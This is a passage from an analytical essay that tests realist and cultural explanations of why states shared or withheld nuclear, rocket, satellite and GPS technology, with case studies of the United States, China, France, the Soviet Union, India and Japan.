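Soviet help to China is the most awkward case that does meet the definition. The Soviet Union could have invaded China across their long border, so on grounds of relative power it should have refused. It was also a superpower, and Kroenig expects superpowers to oppose proliferation. Yet between 1958 and 1960 Moscow gave China key parts for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig attributes this help to a common enemy, the United States. After the Taiwan Strait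 crisis of 1958, Moscow feared that the Americans might attack China, and it helped grudgingly after Beijing complained of too little support.

The dates don't quite fit this explanation, because Moscow had promised China a sample bomb in a secret agreement of October 1957, ten months before the crisis. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted Mao's support within the communist movement. But Moscow refused to deliver the bomb in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. If we judge only settled policy, as we did with the American AI controls in June 2026, the Soviet Union guarded its technology, as the theory predicts. That standard is convenient for the theory, and a critic could fairly ask why French help to Israel, which also ended after a few years, counts as evidence for it.

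Wellerstein's main doubt about Kroenig's argument concerns Pakistan, where a network run by the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig attributes these sales to Pakistan's strategy. Senior Pakistani officials clearly allowed some of them, but it is uncertain who decided what, and an amount too small to matter to a state could still make the people arranging a sale rich. Kroenig's finding that money mattered little rests on national economic data, which do not show bribes.

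### Reactors, rivals and the market

Most nuclear trade is civilian, so it offers many more cases to study than sensitive help does. Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, argued that suppliers use civilian help as a tool of foreign policy, and later tested the idea on more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers favoured their allies and the enemies of their enemies, as Kroenig had found for sensitive help. Democracies also favoured other democracies, which might be evidence that shared values matter, although the richer democracies were on the same side of the Cold War for most of the period. Fuhrmann found little sign that suppliers chose partners according to norms against proliferation.

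Fuhrmann also found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme, because the help gave them trained scientists and a nuclear bureaucracy. Nicholas Miller disagrees in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a power programme gives a country skills it could use for a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to notice and sanctions more damaging, since the country may lose its foreign fuel and equipment. If Fuhrmann is right, states that sell reactors are letting military technology spread more freely than they admit, whereas if Miller is right, they are gaining the kind of leverage that realists expect suppliers to want.

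Neither account explains why the superpowers became less secretive about nuclear technology in the 1950s. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy, a group of weaker states that accept its leadership in return for benefits. A rival can disturb the group by shaming the leader for keeping a benefit to itself or by offering the followers something better. Once Washington and Moscow had begun to share, both risked spreading the bomb, so they worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. This explanation is close to realism, but in it the superpowers compete for followers. On this account, a leader may share a technology because its main rival has caught up, even if none of its allies faces a new threat.

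Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, explains the spread of nuclear weapons by the number of sellers. When there are several, a buyer can play them off against one another, and each seller worries that a rival will offer easier terms, such as fewer inspections. The great powers, which Gheorghe calls thwarters, try to stop dangerous sales. They succeed best when one power dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several, especially if relations among them are poor.

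Gheorghe's theory predicts that most new nuclear states would appear early in the Cold War, when the superpowers were too hostile to cooperate. Seven appeared between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight), and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit one in which the countries that most wanted a bomb got one first. The United States, the first of the seven, had no supplier to buy from and no great power able to stop it.

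Her account is useful here mainly because it centres on foreign availability. She expects policy to loosen as sellers multiply and tighten when they agree on common rules. National culture plays no part in the theory, and neither does the identity of the buyer's enemies, on which Kroenig relies.

### The United States from 1946 to 1958

American policy changed twice in twelve years, which makes it a good within-state test. In 1944 President Roosevelt promised Churchill that British and American atomic scientists would keep working together after the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. The act, which made no exception for Britain, banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress decided that effective international safeguards existed, and put weapon data under strict secrecy.

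Realists would expect the only nuclear power to guard its monopoly, but also to share with allies that can keep secrets. Britain had a poor record on secrecy, and early in 1946 the British physicist Alan Nunn May confessed to passing atomic information to the Soviets while working in Canada. A simpler explanation is that few in Congress knew about the wartime promises to Britain. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if they had. The exclusion of Britain may owe more to secrecy within the American government than to strategy or culture.

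The American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested its own in October 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" at the United Nations. The nuclear powers would contribute material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the American government sign agreements for civilian cooperation, and the United States soon supplied research reactors to many friendly and neutral countries. In January 1955 the Soviet Union offered reactors and training to China and Eastern Europe. At a conference in Geneva that August, scientists from both sides published much reactor data that had been secret.

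Under Atoms for Peace, the United States released much of the basic science and shared reactors selectively through bilateral agreements, but it kept guarding the more dangerous plants. For instance, it supplied Israel with a small research reactor but refused the sensitive help that France later gave, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Kroenig's work. Competition with Moscow for the goodwill of neutral countries could explain why the United States offered them reactors, but a common enemy could not, so Atoms for Peace fits Colgan and Miller's account better than Kroenig's.

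In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and in November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The next July, Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress, a condition that only Britain met. The United States and Britain signed an agreement the following day, and Britain soon built an American warhead design under the name Red Snow. Kroenig excludes this cooperation because Britain already had nuclear weapons.

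American policy on sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain followed the United States' strategic position fairly closely. The McMahon Act ended most sharing in 1946, and the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement restored it. By 1958 the Soviets had hydrogen bombs, so a British leak would do little harm, and a stronger British force would complicate Soviet planning. The change counts against the idea of a lasting strategic culture, which would predict much the same treatment in both years.

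A leader in nuclear technology may also share safety technology with its chief rival. *Keep your enemies safer* reports that the United States gave basic safety and security technology for nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, and more complex technology to Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan after its 1998 tests. A nuclear accident in a rival's arsenal could be a disaster for everyone, so helping a rival prevent one isn't a relative loss. Scientists can teach the skills that complex technology requires without revealing secrets only if they have already built trust by working together, so the difference came from that trust rather than from a nation's position or culture.

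Sigal doubts that the United States opposed proliferation as strongly as Kroenig claims. President Kennedy pressed Israel over its reactor at Dimona but settled for occasional one-day visits controlled by Israel, and in the 1980s Washington put Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's bomb. Sigal's cases suggest that great powers are more lenient with friendly states. Kroenig later compared that idea with his own, that states oppose proliferation wherever they can project military power, and found more support for his own in the period from 1945 to 2000. Both ideas can be partly true, since a government may dislike a friendly state's bomb and still consider another aim more important.

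### China's change of policy

In the 1960s China spoke in favour of proliferation. Its officials held that the bomb was dangerous in the hands of imperialists, but that the superpowers' monopoly would weaken if more socialist or peace-loving states had it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, commits members without nuclear weapons never to acquire them. Chinese officials denounced it as a superpower plot.

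From 1981 to 1986, China gave Pakistan significant quantities of highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design, according to Kroenig, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant worked. China stood to benefit because a Pakistani bomb would keep Indian forces busy. China had fought a war with India in 1962, and India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Khan later said the trade was more even, with Pakistani engineers helping China with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. If so, China also had a technical motive.

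China's policy then changed, although the Communist Party governed throughout. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In May 1996 it promised not to help nuclear plants that were outside international inspection. It issued its first detailed nuclear export rules in 1997, and in 2004 it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export rules.

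Kroenig suggests that China became more cautious as it modernised its forces and began to consider acting abroad, where other countries' nuclear weapons might constrain it. This explanation is realist, but China could still project little power beyond its borders in the 1990s, when its policy changed most. Evan Medeiros, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, gives a fuller account in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007). He finds that American pressure and incentives did much to start the change, and that a growing community of Chinese arms-control experts then helped to sustain it. The 1996 promise followed an American threat of sanctions, after a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges. Shortly before a summit in Washington in 1997, Beijing agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran, and in return President Clinton cleared the way for American companies to sell reactors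 to China.

Pressure from a stronger state is a realist cause, so the case mostly supports explaining policy by a state's international position. But beliefs had also changed, because the experts Medeiros describes had come to see proliferation as bad for China. Johnston's *Social States* (2008) describes a similar change. Chinese diplomats who spent years in arms-control bodies became more sensitive to China's reputation there, and in 1996 China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests although its own arsenal was much less developed than the American one. Realists have trouble explaining that decision, but it doesn't support a theory of lasting national culture either, because the beliefs had changed within about fifteen years.

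The change also had limits. China went on building power reactors in Pakistan after 2004, despite the Suppliers Group's rule against such sales to countries that don't accept full inspection. Beijing said its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered the reactors. If China had simply adopted a new norm, it would probably have stopped. Its conduct is much closer to that of a state that wanted to support Pakistan against India as long as the consequences were acceptable.

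### France, the Soviet Union and China as suppliers

The Soviet Union, China and France differed greatly in culture and government, but each had nuclear weapons or was close to having them when it first supplied another state. In its best-known transfer, each helped a state that shared one of its adversaries. The Soviet Union helped China when both feared the United States, and China helped Pakistan against India. France helped Israel against Egypt, which was supporting the rebellion against French rule in Algeria. French engineers built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona. France also gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis watch its tests. Israel probably had a bomb by 1967. Wellerstein distrusts statistical explanations of political choices, but he thinks the French archives support Kroenig's account of this case.

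The French archives also show disagreement over nuclear help to Israel. Ministers of the Fourth Republic made the agreement. In 1960 President de Gaulle tried to end official help with the reprocessing plant, but French companies completed their contracts. A change in leadership and the separate aims of officials and companies partly explain this, and a model that treats France as a single actor leaves them out.

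France's sales in the 1970s fit the common-enemy explanation less well. France shared no obvious enemy with Taiwan, and its reprocessing deal with Japan looks commercial. France later cancelled reprocessing sales to South Korea and Pakistan after American objections. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, judges the record of American pressure in the 1970s mixed, because Washington didn't consistently put preventing proliferation first and because its diplomacy often mattered less than the other country's basic circumstances. West Germany, which relied on American protection much more than France did, went ahead with its sale to Brazil.

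Kroenig claims that dependence on a superpower discourages supply. Seven of the 14 relationships in his table involve NATO suppliers (five French, one Italian and one West German), but this does not by itself contradict him, because a count of transfers leaves out the many years in which dependent states could have supplied someone and did not. The most telling example is Britain, which resembled France in size and wealth and had tested a bomb eight years earlier, but never appears in the table. After the failed attack on Egypt at Suez in 1956, Britain moved closer to the United States and came to rely on it for missiles, while France set out to become independent of it. This fits Kroenig's theory well, but it leaves open why two similar countries drew opposite lessons from the same defeat, which is where a cultural explanation would have its best chance.

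For the three suppliers, "culture" in the last row of the table below means only that theorists of culture would expect such different countries to behave differently.

| Case | Type of test | Culture predicted | Position predicted | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946–1958 | Within-state | Much the same treatment throughout | Guard a monopoly, then share with allies as it ends | Guarded, then released reactor science and shared designs with Britain | For position, though not for shutting Britain out |
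| China, 1981–2004 | Within-state | Continued approval of proliferation | Share against India, then stop if the cost rises | Shared with Pakistan, then adopted controls | Mostly for position, with some help from new beliefs |
| France, Soviet Union, China | Cross-state | Different policies | Share with an enemy's enemy | All three did so and later became stricter | For position, but the comparison leaves out states that refused to supply |

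### National identity and the norm against proliferation

The best evidence that beliefs shape nuclear policy comes from studies of who seeks the bomb. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans examined how leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India spoke about their own country and its main rival. Leaders who saw the rival as wholly alien and their own nation as at least its equal, whom Hymans calls oppositional nationalists, felt both fear and confidence, and they were the ones who tried to get the bomb. Argentina's leaders thought their country at least Brazil's equal but didn't see Brazil as wholly alien. They built a secret enrichment plant but, according to Hymans, never tried to build a weapon.

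Hymans's account is easier to test than most work on strategic culture, because he can code a leader's speeches before the leader makes a decision. It is also a theory of leaders rather than nations. Australian interest in a bomb rose under John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, and faded under his successor, although Australia's culture is very unlikely to have changed much in three years.

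Hymans's theory doesn't address whether a leader who has the technology will share it. One could extend it by supposing that an oppositional nationalist would arm the enemy of an enemy, but such a leader might equally refuse to trust anyone. Until someone codes the leaders who supplied the technology and compares them with those who refused, the theory explains only why leaders want a bomb. Kroenig would add that wanting one is not enough, since Egypt asked both the Soviet Union and China for sensitive help in the 1960s and neither agreed.

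The norm against proliferation may explain sharing better. Twelve of the 14 relationships in the table began after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but the supplier had already joined the treaty in only two of those twelve, Italy's with Iraq and West Germany's with Brazil. The suppliers in the other ten were France and China, which joined in 1992, and Pakistan, which never has. This agrees with Kroenig's finding that treaty members are less likely to be suppliers.

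Governments choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China stayed out while they wanted freedom to make their own nuclear deals, and joined after they had largely stopped making sensitive deals, so membership may be a result of restraint as much as a cause. The treaty also doesn't ban the sale of a reprocessing plant to a member that accepts inspection. The norm against selling sensitive technology suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which could punish states that ignored it. To distinguish the effect of the norm from the effect of their power, one would need to find a state that gave up a profitable, legal sale when no great power objected.

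Even if the norm caused much of the restraint, it is not evidence for national strategic culture, because it spread among countries with very different histories and changed what several of them did within a few decades. A belief that most governments share can explain why sensitive transfers became rarer everywhere, but not why France built a plutonium plant for Israel while Britain did not build one for any other country.

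## Rockets and satellites

The United States has led in space, or shared the lead with the Soviet Union, since the 1960s. It has passed rocket technology to Japan, restricted what Europeans could do with a satellite it launched for them, pressed Russia not to sell engine technology to India, and given the world a free navigation signal. If American strategic culture is as lasting as its theorists say, it was much the same when the country made all these decisions, which makes them a good series of within-state tests.

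### Launchers and missiles

A satellite launcher and a ballistic missile do nearly the same job. Each has to push a payload to great speed with powerful engines, drop its empty stages on the way and steer accurately. For short ranges, the speed a missile needs is roughly

speed = √(g × range),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A range of 300 km therefore takes about 1.7 km per second, and low orbit takes about 7.8. A rocket that can put even a small satellite into orbit can usually throw a much heavier object a few hundred kilometres.

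Ballistic missiles and space launchers differ mostly in practical ways. A warhead needs a heat shield, and armies want to fire missiles at short notice, so they favour solid fuel, which keeps for years inside the rocket. Space launch crews can take their time, and some of the best launchers burn liquid hydrogen, which boils at −253°C and is a poor fuel for a weapon. But Brockmann and Raju (2022) warn in *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* that the small launchers now in development may resemble ballistic missiles more closely than earlier launchers did.

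In 1987 the G7 set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose 35 current members follow common rules on missile exports. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 km. It also covers their main parts, such as engines, stages and guidance systems. Members promise to refuse nearly all such exports and never to export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive items, including many dual-use parts and materials, which members judge case by case.

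Space launchers fall into Category I because their technology is "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, according to the MTCR website. Under the guidelines, the regime is not meant to impede national space programmes as long as these could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Read strictly, that condition would exclude almost any programme with its own launcher. The rules are not legally binding and, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, set no penalties for violations. Much of their force has come from American sanctions law.

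### Rocket technology for Japan

In the mid-1960s the United States guarded its rocket technology. A 1964 presidential directive restricted exports that could help other countries deliver nuclear weapons, and a 1965 directive restricted help with foreign communications satellites. But in January 1968 the American ambassador in Tokyo, U. Alexis Johnson, offered Japan almost complete cooperation on launchers and satellites.

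Sato and Takaya (2000), in *Analysis of the Legal and Political Background to Cooperation*, describe the debate in Washington that led to this offer. NASA feared Japan would let the technology leak to China, and the Defense Department wanted to discourage all foreign launchers. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency supported the offer. The arms-control agency estimated that Japan, which already made solid-fuel rockets, could build a nuclear-capable missile within three years without American help. It thought helping with liquid-fuel rockets, which are less useful as weapons, would give the United States some influence over what Japan built.

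The State Department also wanted Japan to gain prestige in Asia at the expense of China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. There was also a modest commercial stake, because McDonnell Douglas, which made the Thor-Delta rocket, expected to earn a good deal from licences and technical advice.

The agreement of July 31, 1969, allowed American companies to supply Japan with unclassified technology up to the level of the Thor-Delta rocket. It excluded re-entry technology (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *1969 US-Japan Space Agreement*, 1969). Japan promised to use what it received only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it to third countries without American consent.

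This is roughly what a realist would expect, since Japan was an ally, shared an enemy with the United States and could probably have built missiles anyway. But the decision was close. Officials who shared a national culture and had much the same information disagreed about what American security required, and Johnson's persistence contributed to the outcome.

The United States soon became less willing to share rocket technology with Japan. In 1972 Japan asked for the technology to raise the payload its rocket could carry to high orbit from 130 kg to 350 kg, and the Americans offered to sell the parts without teaching Japan to make them. *National Security Decision Memorandum 306* (Kissinger, 1975) then set out President Ford's decision to limit the remaining transfers to the level of the 1969 Delta rocket and exclude guidance. Japan would also need American approval to launch satellites for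 anyone else, a condition that seems meant more to protect American launch sales than security. By then Japan was a stronger industrial competitor, and President Nixon had visited Beijing, so having China as a common enemy mattered less.

The limits pushed Japan towards its own designs. Krige, Callahan and Maharaj (2013), in *NASA and the Politics of Delta Launch Vehicle Technology Transfer to Japan*, conclude that Japan's experience in the 1970s enabled it to develop its H series of rockets in the 1980s.

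### Symphonie and Ariane

In 1968 France and West Germany asked NASA to launch Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they were building together. The United States had a commercial reason to hesitate, because Intelsat, the international organisation that ran satellite communications, bought nearly all its equipment from American companies. An American corporation, Comsat, managed Intelsat and held a majority of its shares. The White House's *NSAM 338* (1965) made it American policy to promote a single global system. NASA agreed to launch Symphonie for a fee if the satellites were experimental, but their owners would have to comply with Intelsat's rules if the satellites ever went into regular service. The programme's directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a competitor to Intelsat.

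The United States also worried about the military plans of France, which had tested a nuclear bomb in 1960, left NATO's military command in 1966 and was building its own nuclear missiles. Some American officials concluded, as they had about Japan, that civilian rockets would divert engineers from weapons. In *NSAM 354*, Rostow (1966) told government departments that the United States was ready to help Europe's joint launcher organisation under certain conditions. Washington discussed the offer with the Europeans but never put it into effect.

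Over the next few years European governments tried to get a firm promise that the United States would launch their satellites. In 1971 Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that the Europeans wanted this before they would give up their own launcher (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). The Americans had first offered to launch a regional satellite unless Intelsat's members voted it down, but that year they wanted two-thirds of the members to approve it. Comsat and American aerospace companies had lobbied for the change. German officials warned that a more forthcoming attitude might convince other Europeans that they didn't need a rocket, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian.

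Nixon offered launches to all countries on equal terms in October 1972, but kept conditions on launching communications satellites. In July 1973, European ministers approved Ariane, a launcher of their own. An American Delta rocket launched the first Symphonie communications satellite in December 1974, for experimental use only.

Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes an interview in which Hubert Curien, who later ran the French space agency, said that Symphonie helped bring about Ariane. Symphonie was probably not the only cause, since France had launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1965 and had wanted independence from Washington for years, and Europe's previous launcher had just failed. Ariane's commercial success also needed luck. The American space shuttle ran about two years late, which let Ariane win early contracts even though its launches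 cost an average of $24 million, compared with $18 million for the shuttle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Push Europeans for Independence in Space*.

Symphonie offers little support for either theory. A realist could have predicted either generosity to allies who shared a Soviet threat or restriction of competitors who might take business from Intelsat. The timing of the changes fits corporate lobbying better than any change in threats.

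### Cryogenic engines for India

In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The contract included the technology to make them. India wanted to place its own communications satellites in high orbit instead of paying foreigners to launch them. The United States saw a possible missile programme because India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and a long-range missile, Agni, in 1989.

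In May 1992 Washington imposed sanctions on both agencies. In a statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists, it said that all MTCR members considered the deal inconsistent with their guidelines. The engines clearly fell into Category I, but the military case against them was weak, because an army can't keep a missile fueled with liquid hydrogen ready to launch. Indian critics suspected a commercial motive, because the American company General Dynamics had competed for the same contract.

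Russia, which had inherited the contract, was not a member of the MTCR but had agreed to respect its guidelines. In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened more sanctions if the sale went ahead. It also offered Russia contracts potentially worth billions of dollars and a chance to launch American commercial satellites in return for stopping the sale, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. Russia froze the deal in July and later agreed to supply seven engines without the technology. Kempton and Du Preez note in *Up in Arms* that Pakistan and China had also pressed President Yeltsin to cancel.

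S. Chandrashekhar, who worked on ISRO's launchers, told a journalist that he had expected American sanctions and was convinced Moscow was too weak to resist them, but that nobody would listen (*The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR*, The Week, 2026). His reasoning was purely realist and it was right, but he described the forecast after the event, so it is weaker evidence than one published beforehand.

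India then put almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 into the launcher that needed the engine, FlightGlobal reported at the time. The first flight with an Indian-built cryogenic engine failed in 2010, and the first success came in January 2014. American pressure probably delayed India's space programme by many years, but it seems unlikely to have slowed India's missile development, because the later Agni missiles burn solid fuel.

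The United States has since treated India quite differently. It supported India's entry into the MTCR in 2016, and in July 2025 an Indian rocket with a cryogenic upper stage launched NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and ISRO built together. India still had nuclear weapons, and it had more missiles than in 1992, but Washington had come to see China as its main rival and India as a counterweight.

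### Satellites on the munitions list

American law has generally treated commercial satellites as munitions since 1976, so the State Department licenses their export, as it does for weapons. In 1988 the United States began to allow Chinese rockets to launch American satellites. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, Congress required a presidential waiver for each launch. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which had lighter rules.

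In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, an American-built satellite, crashed just after launch. Insurers wanted an explanation before they would cover more launches, so the Chinese set up a review with engineers from the satellite's maker, Loral, and from Hughes, which had lost a satellite on another Chinese rocket. Nobody from the US government took part. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice would improve Chinese missiles, and a 1998 law returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999.

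*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner 2020) points out that the companies' export licences had never covered data about the rocket. The companies had therefore broken the lighter rules, and the government fined them heavily. Congress responded to a leak about rockets by restricting satellites for everyone, including allies such as France and Britain that posed no threat. Realism can explain the fear of China but not the restrictions on these allies.

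The cost of these controls to American companies is disputed. The munitions rules, known as ITAR (International Traffic in Arms Regulations), also apply to any foreign product that contains a listed American part. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore advertised a satellite without such parts, which it could launch on Chinese rockets. In a 2007 government survey, American companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports that the satellite operator Arabsat chose a European supplier over Lockheed Martin in 2003 mainly because it feared the export rules.

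Hoffner thinks the effect has been exaggerated. The collapse of the telecommunications boom hurt American manufacturers at about the same time. Statisticians record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order, so some of the high share of the late 1990s came from sales made under the old munitions rules. The American share was back to 69% in 2013, before the rules changed again. The State Department also found that the French satellite contained American parts for which suppliers had failed to get licences. These objections are strong against the market-share figures but weaker against the survey, though companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report large losses.

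Despite the rules, China developed a large communications satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. But China had been launching its own communications satellites since 1984, and it would very likely have kept improving them whatever Congress did.

The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that two types of satellite no longer needed to be on the munitions list. Congress repealed the 1999 rule in a law that President Obama signed in January 2013, and export control of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department in November 2014. The ban on sales to China stayed, and Hoffner argues that keeping it made the change politically possible.

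The United States has since eased its controls further for friendly countries. In October 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for some spacecraft items exported to Australia, Canada and Britain. A presidential memorandum of January 2025 directed officials to support some Category I exports, including space launchers, to partners with strong export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*. Members of the MTCR, which decides by consensus, have found it harder to agree on policy since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

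### The bar on NASA's work with China

Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies without special clearance, which involves both Congress and the FBI. The rule is known as the Wolf Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Frank Wolf, who was worried about Chinese espionage and about human rights. Almost no commerce was at stake because the rule covers research, not sales.

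The Wolf Amendment is still in force in 2026. In May, the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) identified hundreds of NASA-supported collaborations involving institutions affiliated with China, so the ban has been less strict in practice than its wording suggests. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports on the debate over its repeal.

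China completed its own space station in 2022, and in 2024 it became the first country to bring back rock from the far side of the Moon. Chinese leaders approved the plan for a station in 1992, nearly twenty years before the Wolf Amendment. People sometimes cite American exclusion as the reason for the station, but at most it removed an alternative to building one.

### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose signals let a receiver calculate its position. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilians could use the system without charge. Because an enemy could also use the civilian signal to guide missiles, the Defense Department added deliberate errors to it, a practice called Selective Availability, and kept an accurate, encrypted signal for its own forces.

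With the errors added to the GPS signal, a civilian receiver was accurate to about 100 metres. Engineers soon found that a ground station at a known position could measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so one part of the government was correcting errors that another had introduced.

President Clinton promised in 1996 to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal within ten years and did so on May 1, 2000, which made civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion in three years. The armed forces had also learned to deny the signal in a chosen region without affecting the rest of the world. In the earlier formula, the gain from release (G) had risen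 and the loss if a rival used the signal (L) had fallen. In 2007 the government decided to buy new satellites that could not degrade the signal.

The United States released the GPS signal for civilian use but kept control of the satellites and the military code. Other powers built their own systems because they did not want to depend on a service that Washington could switch off in a war. Russia restored GLONASS, which the Soviet Union had begun. The European Union committed to Galileo in 2002. China launched its first BeiDou test satellite in 2000 and achieved global coverage in 2020.

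Large powers seem to want their own space systems whether or not the leading power shares its technology, and restrictions probably affect the timing more than the decision. Ariane, India's engine and China's satellites followed American restrictions, while Galileo and BeiDou went ahead even after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Planners of both systems had started work while the signal was still degraded, which may explain some of their distrust, but they continued for many years after it became accurate.

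### One culture, several policies

A theory of lasting national culture predicts much the same American treatment in every row of this table.

| Decision | Position predicted | What the United States did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets for Japan, 1969–75 | Share with an ally that could build missiles anyway | Shared, then capped the transfers | For position |
| Symphonie, 1968–74 | Share with allies, or guard against competitors | Launched it but barred commercial use | For neither; company lobbying |
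| Engines for India, 1992–93 | Guard | Blocked the technology and let the engines through | For position, but an easy test |
| Satellites, 1999 | Guard from China, share with allies | Guarded from everyone | Against position as regards allies |
| Satellites, 2014 | Guard from China, share with allies | Did so | For position |
| NASA and China, 2011 | Guard | Barred cooperation | For position, but an easy test |
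| GPS signal, 2000 | Release once the military loss was small | Released | For position, weakly |

American culture may well contain both a faith in free trade and a strong fear of surprise attack, with one or the other prevailing at different times, as a defender of strategic culture could argue. But a forecast would require knowing which will prevail, and in these cases the best guide to that was who the recipient was and whether it could get the technology elsewhere.

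Organisational culture does not predict these decisions any better. The US Defense Department opposed sharing rockets with Japan in the 1960s, as one might expect of a military organisation. But in 2010 its secretary, Robert Gates, led the campaign to loosen satellite export rules because he thought they were driving customers and engineers overseas.

The strongest case for a cultural explanation is the moral element in American policy towards China. The United States imposed sanctions to punish the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, although China was no more dangerous to it afterwards than before. Realists can point out that the Soviet threat, which had made China useful, was fading at the same time, so the moral and strategic causes are hard to separate. The United States has also not applied moral objections consistently. American astronauts docked with a Soviet spacecraft in 1975, and NASA kept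 running the International Space Station with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. The station needs both countries to operate it, whereas NASA had no joint project with China that would have been hard to give up.

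## Arms and technology exports from Japan and Germany

Theories of strategic culture did poorly on American space policy but may do better with Japan and Germany. Both countries soon became rich and technically capable again after 1945, yet for decades they refused to send soldiers to fight abroad, and Japan sold almost no weapons. Although finished weapons are not dual-use technology, they are a useful test because beliefs about force should influence decisions about weapons more than any others. Both countries also made machines and materials with military uses, so we can check whether the same beliefs affected decisions about those too.

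### The cultural argument

The best-known cultural explanation is in political scientist Thomas Berger's 1996 essay *Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan*. Defeat discredited the armed forces in both countries, and politicians on the left and right blamed them for the failure of democracy before the war. When the Cold War led the United States to press for rearmament, the two governments compromised on limited, defensive forces. They justified the compromise with new ideas of national identity. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru described Japan as a "merchant nation", and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer argued that Germany had to bind itself to the West to contain its nationalism. Later politicians took these ideas for granted.

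Berger describes a culture of antimilitarism in Japan and Germany. It is much younger than the cultures Gray describes, because both countries were thoroughly militarist before 1945. Berger's best evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Officials in Bonn and Tokyo wanted to send small forces because they feared that the United States might turn isolationist if it fought alone, but public opinion ruled this out. Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium, which also relied on American protection, did send forces.

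Peter Katzenstein, a political scientist at Cornell, put more weight on how ministries were organised. In *Japan's Security Policy*, Katzenstein and Okawara (1990) report that Japan reserved at least four of the eleven top civilian posts in its Defense Agency for officials from other ministries, including trade and finance. These officials saw security mainly in economic and political terms. Katzenstein and Okawara predicted that the end of the Cold War would not radically change Japanese policy, though they thought Japanese norms were quite open to gradual change.

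Berger made the more specific forecast that change would come at a "glacial" pace unless there was a major shock, such as an attack on a German or Japanese city, or the collapse of the American alliance combined with a new threat. He was also clearer than most writers on strategic culture about what would prove his theory wrong. It would be wrong if a government made a major change that violated the old norms and no demonstrations, political confrontations or changes of government followed.

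### Japan's rules on arms exports

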